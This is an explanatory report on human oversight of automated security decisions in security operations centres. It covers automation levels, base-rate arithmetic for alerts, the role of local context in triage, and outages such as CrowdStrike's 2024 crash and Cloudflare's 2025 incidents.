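# Human oversight of automated security decisions: accountability, context and unintended consequences

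## What an automated security decision is and where people stand in it

An automated security decision is a choice by software whether to take a protective action on a computer system. The software may cut a laptop off from the network because a program on it behaves like malicious code, lock an account that a thief seems to be using, or close an alert as harmless so that nobody looks at it again. Spam filters and antivirus programs have made small decisions like these for decades. Newer products act on whole networks, often using a machine-learning model instead of a rule that a person wrote. Their customers include organisations that run power, water, transport and hospitals.

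In most large organisations, these decisions belong to a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches the organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, describe the SOC as a central unit of people, procedures and tools that monitors office networks, cloud services and industrial equipment. Many organisations outsource part of this work. Crowley (2026), in *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, reports on 444 responses to a yearly survey by the SANS Institute, a security training body. He lists round-the-clock monitoring among the functions that organisations most often outsource, frequently to cover the hours when their own staff are off duty. The human who oversees a decision may therefore work for another company.

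### One decision, step by step

Suppose that at ten past two in the morning a laptop in the accounts office of a water company starts a remote-administration program and connects to a dozen other machines. A monitoring program on the laptop records each process that starts. Firewalls, mail servers and log-in systems keep their own records, and a central log system collects them all. A detector compares the records with signs of known attacks, or with the laptop's normal activity, and raises an alert when the match or the deviation passes a threshold. Cases can also start with a report from a person. In Crowley's survey, 86% of practitioners said that alerts from security software on individual machines trigger a response, 78% named automated alerts from the central log system, and 77% named reports from users.

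The next step is triage, in which an analyst or software judges whether the activity comes from an intruder or, say, a technician doing night maintenance. An analyst would look up the laptop's owner and the maintenance calendar, while software would compute a score. A person or software then picks an action. In many SOCs, a playbook determines this choice. A playbook is a prepared sequence of response steps with conditions, such as isolating a machine if it is a laptop and the score exceeds a set value. Software that runs playbooks can block network addresses, isolate machines, revoke access and write the report with minimal human input, as Mohsin and colleagues note. After the action runs, someone reviews the case to find out whether the alert was right. If it was wrong, they undo the action and restore the earlier state, which is called a rollback.

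A person can be involved in any one of these steps and absent from the others. Even when a playbook runs with nobody watching, whoever wrote its conditions decided, perhaps months earlier, what would happen to this laptop at night.

### What the software can do

The table lists the common actions in order, from barely disruptive to very disruptive. It also shows how each one affects ordinary users when the alert was a false positive, meaning that harmless activity triggered it.

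| Action | What the software does | Cost if the activity was harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Stores a record of the event | Storage space |
| Alert | Puts the event in front of an analyst | Minutes of attention |
| Throttle | Slows a connection or limits an account's requests | Slow service |
| Isolate a machine | Blocks its traffic to and from other machines | One user stops work, or everyone who depends on that server |
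| Revoke credentials | Ends sessions and disables an account, password or key | The owner loses every system the account opens; programs that log in with it fail |
| Change network-wide policy | Alters firewall or access rules for all machines | Whole sites or services can lose their connections at once |
| Install a fix | Replaces software on running machines, often with a restart | Downtime, plus any fault in the new version |

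The order is rough, since isolating the server that checks everybody's password does far more damage than revoking one trainee's account. Fixes come last because they alter the machine itself, while most of the other actions change a setting that staff can restore, though they can't recover the hours lost in the meantime. Isolating a machine and revoking credentials are the usual means of containment (stopping an intrusion from spreading), and much of the argument over automation concerns those two actions. Doing nothing also belongs on the list. When software closes a real alert as harmless, the organisation suffers the consequences later and may never learn that a decision was made.

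### Office computers and operational technology

The costs in the table assume office computing rather than operational technology (OT), the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as turbines, pumps and signals. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) with eight partner agencies in seven countries, also counts building management, fire control and door access systems as OT. It uses "safety" to mean only physical safety, since a fault in this equipment can injure people or destroy property. Its examples include dams, wastewater treatment and road traffic control.

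That changes what a sensible defender protects first. In an accounts office, the main fear is usually that somebody will steal or scramble data, and losing a laptop for an hour is a minor disruption by comparison. In a treatment works, the process has to keep running and stay within safe bounds, and confidentiality comes after both. Suppose the machine in the example is the workstation operators use to watch and adjust the pumps. Isolating it may contain an intruder, but it may also leave the pumps running with nobody able to see the pressure.

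Many OT sites rely on older equipment without standard data formats or much computing power, as CISA and its partners point out, so a detector has less to work with. Some processes also have strict timing requirements, which vary widely by sector, and an AI system in the control path may be too slow to meet them. A stopped plant often has to restart in a fixed order, with checks along the way, and customers have no water or power until it does. Crowley writes that recovery takes days or weeks, compared with hours for office systems.

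Security teams also see less of this equipment. Only 16% of respondents to Crowley's survey said their SOC covers all the industrial, building and other "smart" devices at risk in their organisation, and another 29% said it covers some. In the remaining organisations, an analyst who must approve an action on a pump controller has little more information than the software.

### In, on and out of the loop

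People who write about oversight usually distinguish three positions. A person is *in the loop* if they must approve each action before it happens. A person is *on the loop* if the system acts by itself while they supervise and can stop it. A person is *out of the loop* if the system acts by itself and they learn of it afterwards or not at all.

A finer instrument comes from research on automation in general. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, set out ten levels, building on a scale that Sheridan and William Verplank had devised in the 1970s:

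1. The computer offers no help, and the human does everything.
2. It offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out that suggestion if the human approves.
6. It gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the human.
8. It acts and informs the human only if asked.
9. It acts and informs the human only if it, the computer, so decides.
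10. It decides everything and ignores the human.

At levels 1 to 5, a person must take or approve every action, so the person is in the loop. At level 6, the person is on the loop. Level 7 is harder to place. A supervisor who learns immediately that software has isolated a server, and can release it within a minute, is still effectively on the loop, but one who reads about it the next morning is out of the loop. At levels 8 to 10, the person is out of the loop.

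The model is best known for its ten levels, but its division of tasks into functions matters more here. Parasuraman and his colleagues divided any task into four functions (acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out), each of which can have its own level of automation. The steps of a security decision fit this well. Sensors acquire information, the detector and triage analyse it, the playbook selects an action, and the action is carried out. A SOC might run its sensors at level 10 and its choice of action at level 5, so "automated" or "manual" would be a poor description of the SOC as a whole. The model has no separate function for review after the fact, which security relies on heavily. Its creators also warned that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". They wanted designers to look first at how a given level affects the people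 involved (their workload, their grasp of the situation and their skills), and then at the machine's reliability and the consequences of its errors. Mohsin and colleagues have since proposed a five-level scale for SOC work.

Automatic attack disruption, a function of Microsoft's Defender security software, shows how poorly the three positions fit in practice. According to Microsoft, when the function detects an attack in progress on a device, it immediately contains the device and the user accounts on it, and opens an incident page where the customer's security team can follow events during and after the containment. Nobody approves the action, but people are involved at several other points. Customers can exclude chosen user accounts from automated containment in advance. Microsoft validates each new detector and deploys it in stages before it reaches all customers, and experts continually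 review the AI's decisions. Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* explains that the customer's staff can release the device or re-enable the account once they have finished their investigation. A vendor could accurately call this arrangement human oversight, but a regulator could use the same term to mean that a person must approve each action.

Ordinary SOC practice is similarly loose. Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026*, a survey by a company that sells AI for SOCs, asked users how they validate AI verdicts. Of the respondents, 57% said a human reviews every verdict before the case closes, 40% have senior analysts check a sample, 32% test the system against labelled data or staged attacks, and 19% rely on figures from the vendor. The answers overlap because some teams use more than one method. A team that relies only on the vendor's figures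 has a kind of oversight, but the seller carries it out.

### How far automation has gone by late 2026

AI is now common in security work, but it is still unusual to let it act alone. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) found that 78% of 536 respondents use AI in their security strategy, up from 50% a year earlier, and that 39% apply it to automated incident response. Only 7% of those who use AI called their deployment fully autonomous. Crowley reports that 79% use AI or machine-learning tools, 36% as part of a defined SOC workflow and 43% outside one. For the 43%, the human's role is hard to determine because nobody has defined it.

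Darktrace, another seller of AI defences, asked the most direct question about autonomy. In its *Chapter 3*, 14% of security professionals said that AI in their SOC can take some remedial actions independently, 70% that it can act with human approval, and 13% that it only recommends actions. An article published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, calls "human in the loop" the current norm and cites 86% who allow no remedial action without oversight. That figure is 100% minus the 14% from the same survey, so it adds no independent support. Questions about AI also miss older automation. A rule that locks an account after ten wrong passwords acts without any human involvement, but few people would report it as autonomous AI.

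Some security products now contain threats without human action, but many organisations still do much of their work on known weaknesses by hand. In July 2026, Blackpoint Cyber put an agent on general sale that contains high-confidence threats to Microsoft 365 and Google accounts by itself, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026). InfoQ's *Multi-Agent AI for Production Security Operations* describes a team of AI agents in a large telecom operator's core network that cut average detection and response times by 40% and reduced the human work to a twelfth. In a vendor survey covered by SecurityInfoWatch, 65% of organisations said that at least half of their work on known weaknesses is manual, and 60% said they need more than a week to deal with critical ones.

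Practitioners' trust in AI varies by step. In Bromiley's survey, 49% of respondents had confidence in AI to classify threats without human involvement and 37% had confidence in it to handle incident response, but only 30% had confidence in it to confirm that a threat is real. Response depends on that confirmation, yet some respondents seem to trust AI to respond to a threat but not to confirm that it is real.

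### The arguments in outline

The case for keeping people in charge rests on accountability, context and the harm that a wrong defensive action can do. CISA and its partners make all three arguments for OT, where humans are ultimately responsible for physical safety, operators supply context that the system lacks, and false alarms can cause needless downtime or accidents. Mohsin and colleagues make the argument about context for SOCs generally. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) reports a SANS Institute paper's warning that an attacker could in certain conditions use the new isolation function to disable every user account. One objection to human oversight is that review becomes a formality. Crowley fears an analyst who trusts a tool more than he fears a bad tool. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) describes enterprises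 that face upwards of 3,000 alerts a day, a volume that leaves little time for careful approval. In many of these enterprises, nearly half the alerts go uninvestigated. The other objection is delay. Joe Slowik of the security company Dataminr, quoted in *Cybersecurity Teams Which Don’t Leverage AI are “Doomed to Fail”* (Palmer, 2026), argues that processes built around a human in the loop cannot keep up with attackers. *Autonomous AI Defense* (Aubley, 2026) calls for defensive AI that detects and removes threats at machine speed. Microsoft (2026) reports that a type of phishing campaign that took about fourteen days a year earlier recently took 85 minutes. Slowik still expects humans to make decisions with AI's help, so even here the disagreement is largely about which decisions they should make, and at which step.

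## Why the same alert can mean an attack or ordinary work

The argument that humans add context applies mostly to triage. An administrator who copies a whole database leaves much the same log entries as a thief who copies it, so a detector that reads only the log can't tell them apart. People who want a human involved at this step argue that someone who knows the organisation can. How much that knowledge helps depends first on how rare attacks are among the events a detector examines.

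### The arithmetic of rare attacks

The base rate is the share of observed events that are attacks. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) calculates how a very low base rate affects the alerts that reach an analyst. It begins with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because there are so many healthy people that false positives outnumber true ones by about a hundred to one. People often guess a much higher chance of illness because they ignore how rare the disease is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

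The same reasoning applies to alerts. Write I for an intrusion and A for an alert. The detection rate, P(A|I), is the probability of an alert when there is an intrusion. The false-alarm rate, P(A|not I), is the probability of an alert when there is none. An analyst with an alert on the screen needs a different number, P(I|A), the probability of an intrusion given the alert. Alerts come either from intrusions, with probability P(I) × P(A|I), or from harmless events, with probability P(not I) × P(A|not I). Dividing the first by the sum of the two gives Bayes' rule:

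P(I|A) = P(I) × P(A|I) / [P(I) × P(A|I) + P(not I) × P(A|not I)]

Suppose a network produces a million events a day and 10 of them are malicious. Its detector catches 99% of the malicious events and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the harmless ones. That makes 9.9 true alerts a day (10 × 0.99) and about 1,000 false ones (999,990 × 0.001). Just under 1% of the roughly 1,010 alerts are true.

Improving the detection rate hardly helps, because catching every attack would add only a tenth of an alert per day. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would leave 100 false alerts and raise the share of alerts that are real to 9%. Axelsson reached the same conclusion using an imaginary site that logs a million records and suffers two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records. Even with perfect detection, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to one in 100,000 before two thirds of the alerts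 were real. Studies of operators in settings such as power stations and paper mills suggested to him that most people stop trusting an alarm by the time half its warnings are false.

Axelsson assumed his figures, but measurements now exist. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues) analyses 115 million network alerts that the SOC of an American supercomputing centre recorded between 2018 and 2022. Only 0.01% of them belonged to successful attacks. Even that figure overstates the number of attacks, since one intruder who took over a database server in 2021 set off 1,069 alerts with a single burst of log-in attempts. At least 27% of the alerts came from failed attacks, a share that may be unusually high because the centre keeps parts of its network open to researchers everywhere. In *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security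 Operations Centers*, a review of 119 publications, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) still count the base rate among the main causes of overload in SOCs.

Benign triggers were the largest group in the supercomputing data, at 49%. These are alerts where the detector matched its pattern correctly, but the activity had a legitimate reason. Sharpening the pattern does little about them because the activity does match it, so a person or another source has to supply a fact from outside the log.

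### What one local fact is worth

*SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026), a proposal for bounding what autonomous defence software may do, describes a scenario in which the software treats ordinary work as an attack. Staff are carrying out an approved bulk migration of files on an important application server. The software detects a mass renaming of files, which can also be caused by ransomware, which encrypts files so that criminals can demand payment. The software cuts the server off from the network, ends all open sessions and freezes an account that programs use to log in, and a customer-facing service goes down. The logs are complete, a person can override the software in time, and the rollback works. The only thing missing is the information that a migration was under way. Kang and colleagues constructed the scenario to test their framework, so it is not evidence of how often such mistakes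 happen.

Bayes' rule also shows how much the missing fact would change the odds of an attack. The odds after learning a fact equal the odds before, multiplied by how many times as likely the fact is in an attack as in harmless activity. In the worked example, an alert starts with odds of about 1 to 100. Suppose the organisation keeps a calendar of approved changes, and half of all harmless alerts of this kind coincide with an entry. Attackers rarely know the calendar, so suppose only one attack in a thousand coincides with one. If the analyst finds an entry for this server at this hour, the odds fall by a factor of 500, to about 1 to 50,000. If the analyst finds none, the odds only double, to about 1 to 50.

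The figures are invented, but the imbalance between the two results is typical. Activity that matches a calendar entry is almost certainly harmless, but a missing entry is only weak evidence of an attack because plenty of harmless work is never entered. Software that treats "no change on record" as confirmation of an attack will therefore still be wrong most of the time.

### What analysts know about their own networks

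The best-known study of these judgements, *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), predates the current AI tools. It surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 in seven SOCs, most of them in Britain. The title comes from an analyst who said that "99% of the alarms we generate are false positives" and that the team still had to look at them. When the researchers asked what people meant by this, most of the 99% turned out to be benign triggers, which are correct matches with harmless causes. Many practitioners don't regard these as the tool's errors, which may explain why an earlier interview study by Kokulu and colleagues found practitioners untroubled by false positives.

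In the interviews, analysts described many facts that their detection tools lacked. One customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command that deletes data, and attackers insert it into web forms, so each sale triggered an alert for a database attack. The analysts couldn't turn the alert off because a real attack would look the same. Another team investigated a large transfer of data to an unfamiliar company before learning that their customer had recently bought that company. A third team had been misled when a network went silent on a Friday, which was not a working day there.

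Of the 20 people surveyed, 18 agreed that automated systems alone can't carry out detection and first analysis. However, they were judging the need for their own jobs, and only two of them used machine-learning tools. The interviews also contain evidence against always preferring people, since a human analyst may lack local knowledge. Analysts at outsourced SOCs depend on what the customer chooses to share, and one said some customers' network diagrams are classified, so an analyst may never see them. Human scepticism doesn't always help either. Before the American retailer Target lost its customers' card data in 2013, its SOC in Bangalore passed on a correct malware alarm to colleagues in Minneapolis, who took no action. Staff had also disabled the function that would have deleted the malware automatically.

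*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), a field study at a university SOC, found that triage took local knowledge of systems, users and recurring alerts as well as formal procedures. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 analysts six cases from their own SOC's past alarms. The analysts had half an hour and their usual tools, but no AI. They got 60 of 72 verdicts right (83%) but correctly explained only 22.

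The gap between judging a case correctly and explaining the judgment was widest when developers' ordinary traffic had set off the alarm. The traffic was harmless because of how the business worked, which the logs did not show. Eleven of the 12 analysts judged the case correctly, but only one could explain why. Some said it had felt normal. Moosmann and colleagues conclude that the analysts relied on intuition rather than explicit reasoning, though they allow that some may have known the reason and expressed it badly.

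To an outsider, tacit knowledge like this is hard to distinguish from a lucky guess. Four of the six cases were false alarms, so an analyst who called everything a false alarm would have scored 67%. In a real queue, where attacks are far rarer, the same analyst would score above 99% and miss every intrusion. An 83% success rate is therefore weaker evidence of local knowledge than it seems, particularly with a single SOC and a dozen people.

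### What practitioners report about AI

In Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks*, Bromiley describes AI security tools as "good at structured problems and weak at novel, context-dependent calls". In the 2026 SANS AI survey, 63% of practitioners reported significant shortcomings when AI detects or responds to threats, up from 45% a year earlier. According to Bromiley, the main failures are false positives, trouble with new kinds of threat, and confident wrong answers. About two thirds of respondents said that guidance from an AI security tool had misled their team at least once in the past year, and 9% said it had happened more than 20 times. Only 29% trusted AI to judge unusual behaviour without human involvement.

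These figures show that errors are common, but they don't give an error rate. AI use rose steeply in the same year, so more people could see it fail. The survey would count a tool as misleading even if it misled its users in only five of ten thousand cases, and respondents weren't asked how often human colleagues had misled them. Bromiley works for Prophet Security, and the SANS Institute (2026) lists 14 companies as sponsors, including Google and Microsoft. These companies have commercial interests but no obvious reason to exaggerate the failures of AI, although a vendor can use its rivals' failures to sell its own product.

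Few teams could supply the missing rates, because only 17% formally track the false-positive rate and 25% track recall, the share of real threats that the AI caught. Precision, the share of alerts that prove real, is what Bayes' rule calculates here, and 37% track it. The most common measure, tracked by 45%, is time and money saved.

### If context is data, software can fetch it

The main reply to the argument from context is that most of the facts in these stories are recorded digitally. A change calendar lists migrations, an asset list records each server's purpose and owner, and news of a company acquisition is usually public. An AI agent with access to these sources can check them for every alert, including those no analyst has time to open.

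The experiment by Moosmann and colleagues strongly supports this reply. Participants often complained of missing information, yet nearly everything they asked for was in the logs or the asset database. One case involved more than 31,000 logged events, and the analysts struggled to pick out the fields that mattered. The case that all 12 got right was a scheduled security scan, and the eight who explained it correctly had used the asset database, which recorded the scanner's role. The researchers recommend automatically attaching such details to the alert, along with known business processes and recent infrastructure changes. For recorded facts, then, humans have little advantage over automation and may do worse.

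Agents built on large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, now do part of this work. In *Toward Autonomous SOC Operations* (2026), a combination of LLMs outperformed older machine-learning methods on logs and incident tickets from working SOCs, and produced fewer false positives than single models. Organisations have also begun to write down what their experienced staff know. Practitioners quoted in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) describe an LLM that trains new employees at an office with high turnover, and another that lets junior analysts search a knowledge base in ordinary language.

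*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) tests agents that must query a central log system before deciding whether to escalate an alert. It argues that tools alone don't make an investigation reliable, because an LLM's judgement shifts with the text around the question, and asking the model to check itself often leaves an unsupported conclusion in place. How the agent organises its reasoning also matters. Evidence from live use is also scarce. Ndichu and colleagues classify only a small subset of the 87 core studies in their review as production or field evidence, and they identify transfer from one organisation's network to another as a persistent gap. An agent that does well on one company's logs may not recognise normal activity at another.

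### What the records leave out

Some context is never recorded. An analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues about a sudden flood of diagnostic traffic that puzzled both the SOC and the networking team at the next desks. Somebody had installed a new security tool without telling either team. An agent would have found nothing about it in the calendar, but the analysts didn't know about it either and had to ask around. Another SOC routinely contacts customers when a server goes quiet, and some customers only then learn that their own staff changed it. Software can send that message too. Somebody who knows about the change still has to answer, but they only need to supply a fact, not approve an action.

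Records also list planned work but not its side effects. In a second scenario from Kang and colleagues, maintenance leaves a clock slightly wrong. One-time log-in codes depend on the time, so many legitimate users' codes begin to fail. The software classifies this as an attack with stolen passwords and revokes credentials across the whole organisation. A calendar could have shown the maintenance but not the clock error. Linking the maintenance to the failed codes takes technical knowledge, which an LLM may well have, and a reason to look for a harmless cause before acting.

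Outdated records are more dangerous than missing ones because they are harder to detect. Kang and colleagues want software to fall back to giving advice when information about changes is missing or out of date. A program can easily detect a missing entry, but it has much more trouble detecting that a migration finished early, or that a server on the asset list took over a different job last month. Triage criteria also become outdated. *REFINE* (2026) criticises earlier AI systems for applying a fixed policy while the organisation's idea of what deserves attention keeps changing. A human reviewer who consults the same outdated list will make the same mistake unless they know about the change.

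Attackers can also shape the context. Axelsson warned that an intruder could gradually teach a self-adjusting detector to treat illegitimate activity as normal. Exploiting a change calendar is quicker. An intruder who can read the calendar can start encrypting files during the migration, and one who can write to it can add an entry of their own. The entry in the migration example was valuable because only one attack in a thousand coincided with such an entry, compared with half of the harmless alerts. If half of all attacks also came with a matching entry, the entry would not change the odds, and software that still used the old rate would let the attack through. People can fall for a forged entry too, though an analyst who was in the meeting about the migration has a source that the intruder can't edit. Ndichu and colleagues list resistance to manipulation among the gaps in research on AI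 screening.

Even when the probability that an alert is real is known, the right response depends on the losses at stake. Let p be that probability, H the loss that isolating the machine would prevent if the alert is real, and C the cost of isolating it if the alert is false. Isolation is worthwhile when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C, or equivalently when p exceeds C / (C + H). Suppose that isolation would prevent £100,000 of damage by an intruder. For a laptop that costs £100 to isolate, the threshold is about 0.1%, so even an alert with a 1% chance of being real justifies isolation. For a server whose isolation stops a service and costs £50,000, the threshold is about 33%, so the same alert falls far short of justifying it.

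Better data can improve the estimate of p, but H and C depend on what the organisation cares about, which the log doesn't record. Outsourced SOCs often leave that judgement to the customer. One analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues that his team monitors and notifies but has no authority to shut down communications. *REFINE* notes from earlier interviews that managers and analysts disagree about SOC work, so even a single organisation may have no agreed values for H and C. Software can apply the values once somebody with the authority has set them, but they change over time. For example, cutting off a payroll server causes little disruption on most days and a great deal on the day before wages are due.

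## How a protective action can cause the harm it was meant to prevent

The threshold C / (C + H) is only useful if somebody can estimate C, the cost of a wrong action, before acting. In the incidents below, C was far higher than anyone expected, usually because a change affected machines or services that the people making it had not considered. Few of the incidents involved software wrongly isolating or blocking something on its own. In most, people wrote an update, ran a scan or changed a setting, often to improve security, and automation spread the effects further and faster than they could follow. The incidents are still relevant because software that acts alone works on the same networks, and because the companies involved published unusually detailed accounts. They are also a test of the case for human approval, since people had already made or approved several of the changes.

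### Hidden dependencies

In March 2008, Unit 2 of the Hatch nuclear power plant in Georgia shut down automatically after an engineer updated the software on a computer on the plant's office network. The computer collected chemical and diagnostic data from a control system, and the software synchronized the data on both. When the engineer restarted the computer, the data on the control system reset as well. The safety systems interpreted the missing values as a drop in the cooling water level and shut down the reactor, which stayed offline for 48 hours.

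A security fix that needed a restart could have had the same effect as this update, which was not a security fix. According to the operator, technicians at the plant knew that the office and control networks could exchange data, but the engineer did not know that a restart on one side would force a reset on the other. An approver from the control room might have asked about the connection, but a manager in the office IT department would probably have approved a routine update to an office computer.

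The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes similar surprises in its guide to securing industrial control systems. Two involved a ping sweep, a routine scan that sends a short message to every address on a network to find out which machines answer. Office computers handle these scans without trouble, but during one sweep of an industrial network, a nine-foot robotic arm that had been on standby swung through 180 degrees. During another, meant only to produce an inventory, a control system in a chip factory froze and the factory lost $50,000 worth of silicon wafers. In a third case, a gas utility hired consultants to test the security of its office network. They strayed into a part connected to the pipeline controls and locked up the controls, so the utility could not send gas through its pipelines for four hours.

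A scan changes no settings, so most people would rank it among the least disruptive actions, next to logging. One gas utility commissioned a security test, but its approval did not protect it because the consultants went beyond what it had intended. Someone who knew the old controllers could have prohibited scans of that part of the network. Official guidance on operational technology (OT) advises caution with active methods because they can disrupt such equipment.

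Large modern networks have hidden dependencies too. Cloudflare filters and delivers traffic for many websites. Its Bot Management product uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a person rather than a program, and customers can block requests with low scores. The model needs a file listing the traits to examine. A database query produced a new version of this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent it to every machine on its network.

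On 18 November 2025, engineers changed the permissions on that database to make its queries more secure and reliable (Cloudflare, 2025). The query then also returned entries from a second set of tables, so the file more than doubled in size. The software that handled traffic had room for 200 traits and normally used about 60. When the longer file exceeded the limit, the newer version of the software crashed, and visitors to customers' websites saw error pages. The older version kept running but gave every request a score of zero, so customers who blocked bots turned away real visitors.

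No person could usefully approve a file that changes 288 times a day. Someone could have reviewed the permission change, but the danger came from an easily missed assumption in a query elsewhere, that the database would list each column only once. A simple automatic check would have worked better. Cloudflare has since changed its procedures so that a machine keeps using the old file if it can't read the new one.

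### The same change on every machine

CrowdStrike sells security software that customers install on their own computers. Its sensor watches for attacks and runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) distinguishes new sensor code from new detection content. The company tested new code extensively and released it in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Detection content, which counts as data rather than code, is a set of patterns for the sensor to look for. CrowdStrike sent it out quickly, without those stages, so that sensors could keep up with new kinds of attack.

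On 19 July 2024, new detection content from CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. The company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between a definition file, which described a type of pattern with 21 fields, and the sensor's code, which supplied only 20 values to compare with them. The mismatch did no harm for almost five months because every pattern of that type had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never looked up the missing value. One of the new patterns had a specific criterion in that field, so the sensor tried to read a 21st value, read memory past the end of the list, and crashed the operating system.

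The content had passed every check that CrowdStrike applied to it. An automatic validator examined the new patterns but assumed that 21 values would arrive. The original tests used data that a person had chosen by hand, with wildcards in the last field. CrowdStrike says it released the new patterns because of the earlier testing, its trust in the validator and the success of four earlier releases of the same type. A human approver would have had the same reasons for confidence and would very likely have approved the release.

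A trial on a few dozen of the company's own Windows machines would almost certainly have exposed the fault. An affected machine crashed the next time Windows reported an event of the relevant type, so the trial might have needed only minutes. Instead, more than 8 million Windows systems went into a loop of crashes and restarts, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. Staying a version or two behind on the sensor code did not protect cautious customers, because the new content went to any online Windows machine with a sensor released since February.

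Cloudflare's second outage, on 5 December 2025, began with a deliberate human decision. Engineers were gradually increasing how much of each request the company's firewall could inspect, from 128 kilobytes to one megabyte, to protect customers against a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites (Cloudflare, 2025). An internal testing tool could not handle the larger size, and the engineers decided to turn it off because it had no effect on customers' traffic.

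Cloudflare's engineers used a kill switch, a control for quickly disabling a rule that misbehaves, and followed the written procedure. But nobody had ever applied the switch to this type of rule. Doing so triggered a years-old bug in the code, and some older servers began to answer every request with an error message. The command went through a configuration system that reaches the entire network within seconds, and sites went down for customers who accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic.

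The engineers released the firewall change in stages because they considered it risky, but they switched off the unused tool everywhere at once, which they considered trivial. A second approver would probably have made the same judgment, because nothing about switching off an unused tool suggested danger. Approval is generally a weak safeguard in such cases because approvers give most attention to changes that look dangerous. A rule that every change must go out in stages also covers the ones that look safe.

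### Harm that outruns notice

A person on the loop can stop a system while it acts, but only after noticing that something is wrong and identifying the problem. The table compares how long those steps took with how long the damage lasted.

| Incident | Reach | Change withdrawn | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024 | More than 8 million Windows systems | After 78 minutes | About 99% of sensors online ten days later |
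| Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 | Most of the company's core traffic | About three hours after the first errors | All services normal after a little over five and a half hours |
| Cloudflare, 5 December 2025 | About 28% of its web traffic | After 24 minutes | Complete after 25 minutes |

In December, the faulty setting reached the whole network within a minute. Automatic alerts led staff to declare an incident two minutes later. Even a supervisor who watched the screen continuously and reacted at once could only have shortened the outage.

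In November, staff noticed the trouble almost as quickly but misunderstood it. An automatic test detected errors at 11:31, three minutes after they began to affect customers. The database permissions were changing one part of the system at a time, so the query sometimes produced a good file and sometimes a bad one, and the network kept recovering and failing again. This looked more like an attack than an internal fault. By coincidence, Cloudflare's public status page, which runs on another company's equipment, failed at the same time, and some engineers suspected an attack on both. Cloudflare says the team became confident of the real cause at 13:37, more than two hours after the first errors.

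A malfunctioning defence often looks like an attack to the people running it, since both stop legitimate users from getting through. Cloudflare's engineers lost time because they mistook the malfunction for an attack. An automated responder that made the same mistake might have blocked more traffic and made the outage worse. A human who can doubt the first explanation is valuable at this point, though Cloudflare's engineers also started with the wrong one.

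### Undoing the change without undoing the harm

Rollback restores a setting but may not repair the damage already done. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty content after 78 minutes, which protected machines that came online later. It helped much less with machines that had already crashed, because a computer that fails at every start may not stay up long enough to download the correction. In many organisations, somebody had to start each machine in a recovery mode and delete the file by hand. By 29 July, ten days later, about 99% of the sensors were online again. Because that number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, recovery was nearly complete.

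Anyone who approves a change because "we can always roll it back" is assuming that the earlier version still exists and that it can reach a machine in the failed state. CrowdStrike still had the earlier version but often could not get it to the failed machines. A rollback also cannot reverse some losses, such as the wafers lost in NIST's chip factory or the gas that the utility failed to deliver.

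Security controls can also hinder the people repairing a fault. *Code Orange* (2025), the company's plan for preventing further outages, reports that in both incidents Cloudflare's own security systems kept engineers from tools they needed. Customers had a similar problem in November. The customer log-in page used Cloudflare's test for telling people from bots, which had failed, so customers who were not already logged in could not log in to change their settings and route around the fault.

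Cloudflare has since built backup ways to authorise access to 18 important services, and in April 2026 more than 200 staff practised using them. These routes bypass normal access controls in an emergency, so they would also be useful to an intruder. The company has accepted some extra security risk in exchange for faster recovery, which seems reasonable after two outages in three weeks.

### When an attacker sets off the defence

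An attacker can also cause a shutdown on purpose, without breaking into anything, by triggering an automatic defence that works as designed. A common rule locks an account after ten wrong passwords. At a company with 2,000 employees, anyone who can guess the usernames can lock every account with 20,000 wrong passwords, which takes less than seven minutes at 50 attempts a second. Firewalls that block the source of an attack have a similar weakness, because an attacker can forge the sender's address for some kinds of traffic. If the forged address belongs to the company's payment provider, the firewall cuts off the payments. The warning about Microsoft's new isolation function describes the same kind of attack, in which an attacker could in certain conditions use the function to disable every user account.

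More accurate detection doesn't solve this problem, because someone really is attacking the accounts and p is already close to 1. But the attacker has made C very large, and H, the loss that the lockouts prevent, may be small if the attacker never expected to guess a password. The mistake is to calculate C for one account at a time, as an hour of one person's lost work, when locking all 2,000 accounts stops the whole company from working.

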